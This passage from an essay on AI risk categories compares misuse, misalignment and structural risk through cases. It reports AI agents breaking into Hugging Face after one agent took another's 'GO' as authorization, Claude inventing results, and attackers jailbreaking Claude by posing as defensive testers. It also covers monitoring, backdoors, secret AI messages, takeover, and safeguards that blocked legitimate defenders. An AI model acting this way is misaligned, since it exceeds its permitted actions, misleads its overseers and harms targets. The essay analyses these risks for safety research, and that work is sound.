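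Their main example is the Uber crash of March 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but the car had detected the woman it hit early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Uber could have hired better engineers, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

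AI can also create such pressures. If it makes submarines and missile launchers easier to find, a country may fear losing its ability to retaliate and decide to strike first in a crisis. War could then start even though nobody had misused AI and no AI system had failed. Some historians explain the First World War in a similar way. In their account, the trains ran as planned, but Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all.

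The best reply is that the last step is often the easiest to change. Leaving the emergency braking system on would have prevented this crash whatever the pressures inside Uber. Changing those pressures takes laws, and between countries it takes agreements that no higher authority can enforce. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, later vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. Engineers can't fix that problem, and an agreement would need a shared definition of it, a line that nobody may cross, a way to monitor compliance and the means to punish violations. Countries have sometimes managed this, as with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to use the structural perspective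 alongside the other two, so this reply doesn't really count against them.

### Grace's example of a bad outcome that nobody aimed at

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, classifies disasters by whose values they reflect. She calls a disaster misuse if the people involved wanted the bad outcome, misalignment if the AI wanted it, and an accident if the people in power didn't want it but it happened through error.

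She then describes a man called Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it and struggle if he doesn't. He suspects that if firms keep buying such systems, AI will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as firms buy petrol vehicles even if their owners expect climate change to be a catastrophe. In the end the systems spend all the resources in the universe on keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

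The outcome sounds like misalignment because it satisfies the AI systems' strange values, but it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which sounds like misuse. It could also be an accident, since the lawmakers who left the decision to Bob may have made a mistake. Grace writes that Bob and the AI "chose it together", and she considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

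Stricter definitions resolve part of the puzzle. Anderljung and Hazell count only intended harm as misuse, and Bob foresees the harm but doesn't intend it, so his case becomes misalignment with a structural cause. But the label "misalignment" alone doesn't explain why Bob's decision is so hard to change. If a million firms face the same choice, his refusal leaves 999,999 systems running, so he would sacrifice his business with almost no effect.

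The problem in Grace's story also has two possible remedies, and either could be enough. A system that shared people's values would be safe to sell to Bob, and an enforceable law against selling the misaligned one would protect everybody from it. The words "misuse" and "misalignment" help people find remedies like these, as long as nobody insists that only one of them applies.

### Krueger's objection to "accident"

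In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (January 2023), David Krueger argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to it for a large personal benefit. "Misuse" makes such people sound like supervillains, and "accident" makes the disaster sound unpredictable.

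His post includes a slide on legal notions of blame. American criminal law often distinguishes four levels, which would look like this at the hospital:

- Purpose: a thief tells the agent to copy the patient files because he wants to sell them.
- Knowledge: the board is practically certain that the agent will leak some files, and uses it because it saves money.
- Recklessness: the board knows there is a serious chance of a leak and ignores it.
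- Negligence: the board never considers leaks, although any sensible board would have.

Only the thief's case is clearly misuse. The two-way division puts the board's conduct in the same category as a leak nobody could have prevented.

Krueger's readers raised several objections. Rohin Shah thought the word "structural" might excuse a careless company more than "accident" does, because it sounds as if no particular person or organization did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

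Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, defended the idea behind the word. He wanted a word for the case where an AGI kills everyone even though the people who turned it on didn't want that. He found that newcomers assume he means an AGI whose operators wanted it to kill everyone, which seems realistic to them, even after he has insisted many times that he means the unintended case. CSIS found that policymakers are still less aware of misalignment than of misuse, which suggests that his reason holds in 2026.

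Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought the useful question was whether the developers intended the bad outcome. If a would-be dictator lost control of his AI, Bensinger would call the result an accident, because what the man wanted made no difference to it. He also opposed a reader's suggestion to speak of "recklessness" instead, because a researcher who doesn't feel reckless would assume the warning was meant for somebody else. Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intended" includes results that the developers foresaw but didn't aim for, the same question that makes Bob's case difficult.

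Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. He imagined two countries at war, each with an AGI that does what its generals ask, and humanity dying in the crossfire. He would call this neither an accident nor misuse. Krueger said he objected mainly to treating the two words as the only options. The word "misalignment" mostly avoids the argument over blame, since it describes what the system did without assigning fault.

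### Ngo's "misaligned coalition"

Richard Ngo went further in a 2024 talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he had done at OpenAI, and proposed getting rid of the distinction. He argued that people misuse a tool by operating it themselves, but will misuse an agent by giving it a task to carry out on its own. He expected a misused agent and a misaligned one to look identical in many ways "except for the very first bit", which he thought might be the wrong thing to organize a field around.

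He argued that researchers who tried hard to prevent misuse would end up doing much of the same technical work as those trying to prevent misalignment.

| Misalignment problem | Misuse problem | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what an AI system does | Monitoring what users ask it to do | Much of the same monitoring equipment |
| Finding a model that hides its aims until it sees a chance to act | Finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted in the model | Some inputs make the model behave completely differently |
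| AI systems passing each other secret messages | People jailbreaking a model | An input gets a model to do something bad |
| An AI system seizing power | A few people using AI to seize power | Somebody has to notice and stop an illegitimate takeover |

Ngo thought that, for governments, who is involved matters more than whether the case is misuse or misalignment. People who picture terrorists making biological weapons usually want to keep powerful models out of public hands. But states have built most of the worst biological weapons, and they will have powerful AI anyway. Someone worried about states might want more open models, to help defenders. Misalignment also varies with who is involved, since a misaligned model on one server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military uses everywhere.

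Ngo proposes replacing the distinction with the idea of a *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a company that breaks the law. It may be unclear whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge, but he thinks outsiders can usually respond the same way in either case. He would sort coalitions by size instead of by who controls them. People who fear small coalitions worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear large ones worry about too few people controlling it. He suspected that Democrats lean towards the first worry and Republicans towards the second, and he wanted a way of thinking that would keep AI safety from splitting along party lines.

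*AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports his view on defences. It finds that many of the measures that would prevent a person from seizing power with AI would also help prevent an AI takeover, including monitoring, openness about what models can do, and security against insiders who tamper with training. An alignment audit, for example, can check whether somebody has made a model secretly loyal to themselves.

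But the definition requires someone to decide which ways of gaining power are illegitimate, and a government will rarely call its own methods illegitimate. It also leaves out the many cases in which no one is trying to gain power. A fraudster who sends a thousand emails wants money, and the hospital's agent was only trying to finish the accounts.

Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind prefers more categories. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, she observed that very smart people were talking past each other, and that it helped to be clear about the technical paths by which AI could cause harm. She uses four categories: misuse, systemic risks, accidents and misalignment. An accident, in her sense, happens when an AI system with power over important decisions causes a bad outcome without aiming at it. Someone who studies how a model comes to aim at the wrong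 thing needs to separate accidents from misalignment, and the term "misaligned coalition" doesn't help them do that.

Other proposals keep the familiar names but let the categories overlap. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power as families of scenarios that can occur together.

### Ngo's claim tested on two real attacks

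The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 are a good test of the distinction. AI agents carried out most of a real attack in both cases, under people's direction in the espionage campaign but without anyone's orders in the break-in.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the Chinese state-sponsored group worked. Its operators chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They told Claude it was helping a real cybersecurity firm with defensive tests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a weakness, and writing and using code to exploit it, and the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving this work. Anthropic estimates that people stepped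 in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for instance to approve the break-in or the use of stolen passwords. The group succeeded against only a handful of its targets.

OpenAI's agents also sometimes waited for approval, but they got it from each other. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's system, noting that its instructions didn't cover harming real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. According to OpenAI, the first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

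Hugging Face could not see this difference. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had traced the agents to OpenAI, treats them as an attacker's tools. The company reported the incident to the police and wondered whether the attacker had jailbroken a commercial model or used an unrestricted open one. Not knowing the agents' origin did little harm to the response, because Hugging Face had to make the same repairs whoever was behind the attack. This fits Ngo's prediction well.

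The two attacks look less alike from the developers' side.

| Defence | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The victim fixes the holes and replaces credentials | Useful | Useful |
| The developer monitors its AI in real time | Useful: the sustained activity eventually triggered detection | Would have been useful, but OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests |
| The developer bans accounts and checks customers | Useful, though the group could try other accounts or models | No use, because the agents were OpenAI's own |
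| The developer runs tests with no route to the internet | No use, because the operators were customers attacking from outside | Would have been useful |
| The developer trains models to stop when a task is impossible | Little use, because the operators chose the tasks and wanted results | Would have addressed a main cause |
| The developer trains models to distrust orders from other agents | Little use, because the orders came from the account's users | Would have been useful |

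Monitoring is the clearest case of a defence against both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI calculates that the system it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company has since told staff to pause any activity that sets off the most severe alerts if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff can follow this rule before anyone knows whether a person or a model is responsible.

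Most of the other defences depend on how the attack began. OpenAI could end its agents' attack by stopping its own tests, whereas Anthropic spent ten days finding and banning accounts, and the people behind them were still free afterwards. A government can threaten or punish such people, but in the Hugging Face case it could only act against OpenAI, as California later did. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, prevention also requires work on the causes, which were different in the two attacks.

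Training models to refuse hacking requests is an awkward remedy in both cases. The spies pretended to be running a security test and OpenAI was actually running one, so a model that refused all such work would have been useless to both, but also to honest defenders. Hugging Face had this problem when it tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The models' safeguards against misuse couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, which hindered the cleanup after a misalignment incident. The company used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines instead.

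The espionage campaign hints at the opposite problem. Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. Alignment researchers want models to report honestly to their users, but that honesty would have made Claude more useful to the operators.

### Making AI obedient can help the wrong people

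Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, develop this into a general argument about AGI, which they define as AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. Instrumental convergence might lead a misaligned AGI to take control from humanity. An AGI aligned with its operators would do what they want, and some operators might want to rule everybody else. By definition, the AGI would be powerful enough to help them. Misuse on that scale requires alignment, because nobody can carry out a long plan using a system that doesn't follow instructions.

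They don't think this dilemma is inescapable in principle, because it depends on whom the system is aligned with. If the system serves the members of group *A* and gives no weight to anyone else, the members can use it against outsiders. If *A* includes everyone whose interests matter morally, there are no outsiders to harm. But in practice, anyone with enough access to the system can retrain it to serve a smaller group.

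Alignment can also be *static*, meaning that a system's goals match its operators' goals now, or *dynamic*, meaning that they continue to match as the operators' goals change. Suppose a president asks an AI system to help run a fair election, then decides to cancel the election. A system with only static alignment would keep helping to run it, while a dynamically aligned one would help cancel it. But if the president had a good reason to postpone the election, such as an earthquake, the system with only static alignment would work against him, and a dynamically aligned one would help him postpone it.

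Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a tyrant's plans. Another might pose risks of both misuse and misalignment because it is obedient enough to help with a single catastrophic attack but not reliable enough to rule out a takeover.

Some invented figures show why it helps to count the two risks separately. Suppose a new training method lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 5% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 10%. If only one of these can happen, the total risk falls from 22% to 15%. The method is worth using, but someone who looked only at takeover would think it reduced the risk by fifteen percentage points instead of seven. If the chance of misuse rose to 20% instead, the total would be 25% and the method would make things worse. Someone who recorded only the total would not know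 which risk to work on next.

### Whether current methods have this effect

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several alignment methods probably increase the risk of misuse. RLHF trains models to be helpful and honest, which also makes them more useful to a poisoner. It trains them to be harmless too, but anyone who can retrain a model can cheaply remove its harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that their variant, in which an AI system supplies the feedback, could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Another method, representation engineering, directly alters a model's internal activity, for example to make the model more honest, but it can equally be used to make the model less honest.

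How dangerous a method is depends on who can use it. Anyone who can type to a model can try to jailbreak it. Retraining needs more access, and representation engineering needs access to the model's internal workings. Developers have that access, and so do people who steal a model or download an open one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry a good deal about developers, because developers are skilled at changing models and a government could force them to do it.

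Corrigibility shows the conflict most clearly, because if a system's goals can be corrected, people who take control of the system can also change those goals for the worse. A highly capable AGI with a fixed goal of resisting misuse might defend itself against such people. But if its idea of misuse were mistaken, it would also resist the people trying to correct it.

One objection is that a model aligned with a responsible developer would refuse to help criminals. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote that no company had succeeded in preventing misuse, and they saw no compelling reason to expect that any would. FAR.AI's results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that safeguards have improved since then. The trade-off therefore looks weaker than it did in 2025 for those models' ordinary customers, but it is as strong as before for open models, stolen models and the developers themselves.

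### Ways to reduce both risks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look first for social measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, which they call "uniform improvements". They suggest slowing the race between developers, requiring outside assessments before release, making companies liable for harm, and checking who rents large amounts of computing power. None of these makes a model more obedient, so they avoid the trade-off. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge. It lets more people misuse the model or run it without safeguards, but it also helps independent safety researchers and makes it harder for a few companies to hold all the power.

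They expect social measures to do more against misuse than against a sudden AI takeover. Misuse depends on people's motives, access and resources, which laws and institutions can influence. Institutions may be able to do little once someone releases a sufficiently powerful system that aims to take over.

Among technical approaches, they favour robustness, which makes misuse harder without giving anybody finer control over the model. But a perfectly robust model with bad goals would also resist correction. They also recommend AI control, the kind of monitoring and restriction that Kapoor and Narayanan want. But control works for whoever is in charge, so a dictator could use it to get work out of an AI system that would otherwise refuse to help him.

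They propose a research programme called "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving people precise control over what AI systems do. One possibility is to give systems limited goals. A system told to "have fun tonight" is finished by tomorrow, but one told to "maximize pleasure" always has a reason to seek more power. The programme is still mostly an idea, and companies have little commercial reason to pursue it, because customers pay for AI that does precisely what they ask. Two of their other suggestions would be easy to adopt now. Technical papers on alignment could include a short assessment of whether the method helps malicious people, and safety tests could cover misuse by developers and thieves as well as by users.

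Ngo's term covers the danger that worries Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, since a tyrant and his obedient AI system are a misaligned coalition. Ngo thinks outsiders seldom need to know who is in charge of a coalition, but an engineer deciding whether to make a model more obedient does need to know, because more obedience helps if the AI system is the problem and makes things worse if the people are.

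### Asking more than one question about each case

That is a good reason to keep both words, but Grace and Krueger are right that many cases don't fit under just one. It works better to treat misuse, misalignment and structural risk as three questions to ask about each case.

| Case | Did somebody intend the harm? | Did the AI do something that neither its developers nor its users intended? | Did competition or other incentives contribute? |
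|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, 2018 | No | Partly: it didn't recognize a pedestrian, but engineers had switched off the brake on purpose | Yes |
| Bob's business AI | No, though Bob foresaw it | Yes | Yes |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes | Only when it invented results | Probably, since states compete for secrets |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Bensinger's would-be dictator | Yes | Yes | Depends on the case |

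Bensinger would classify the dictator's case as an accident, which describes the outcome well enough. But the police could have prevented it by keeping the dictator away from the AI system, and an official who considered only how to prevent accidents might not think to involve the police.
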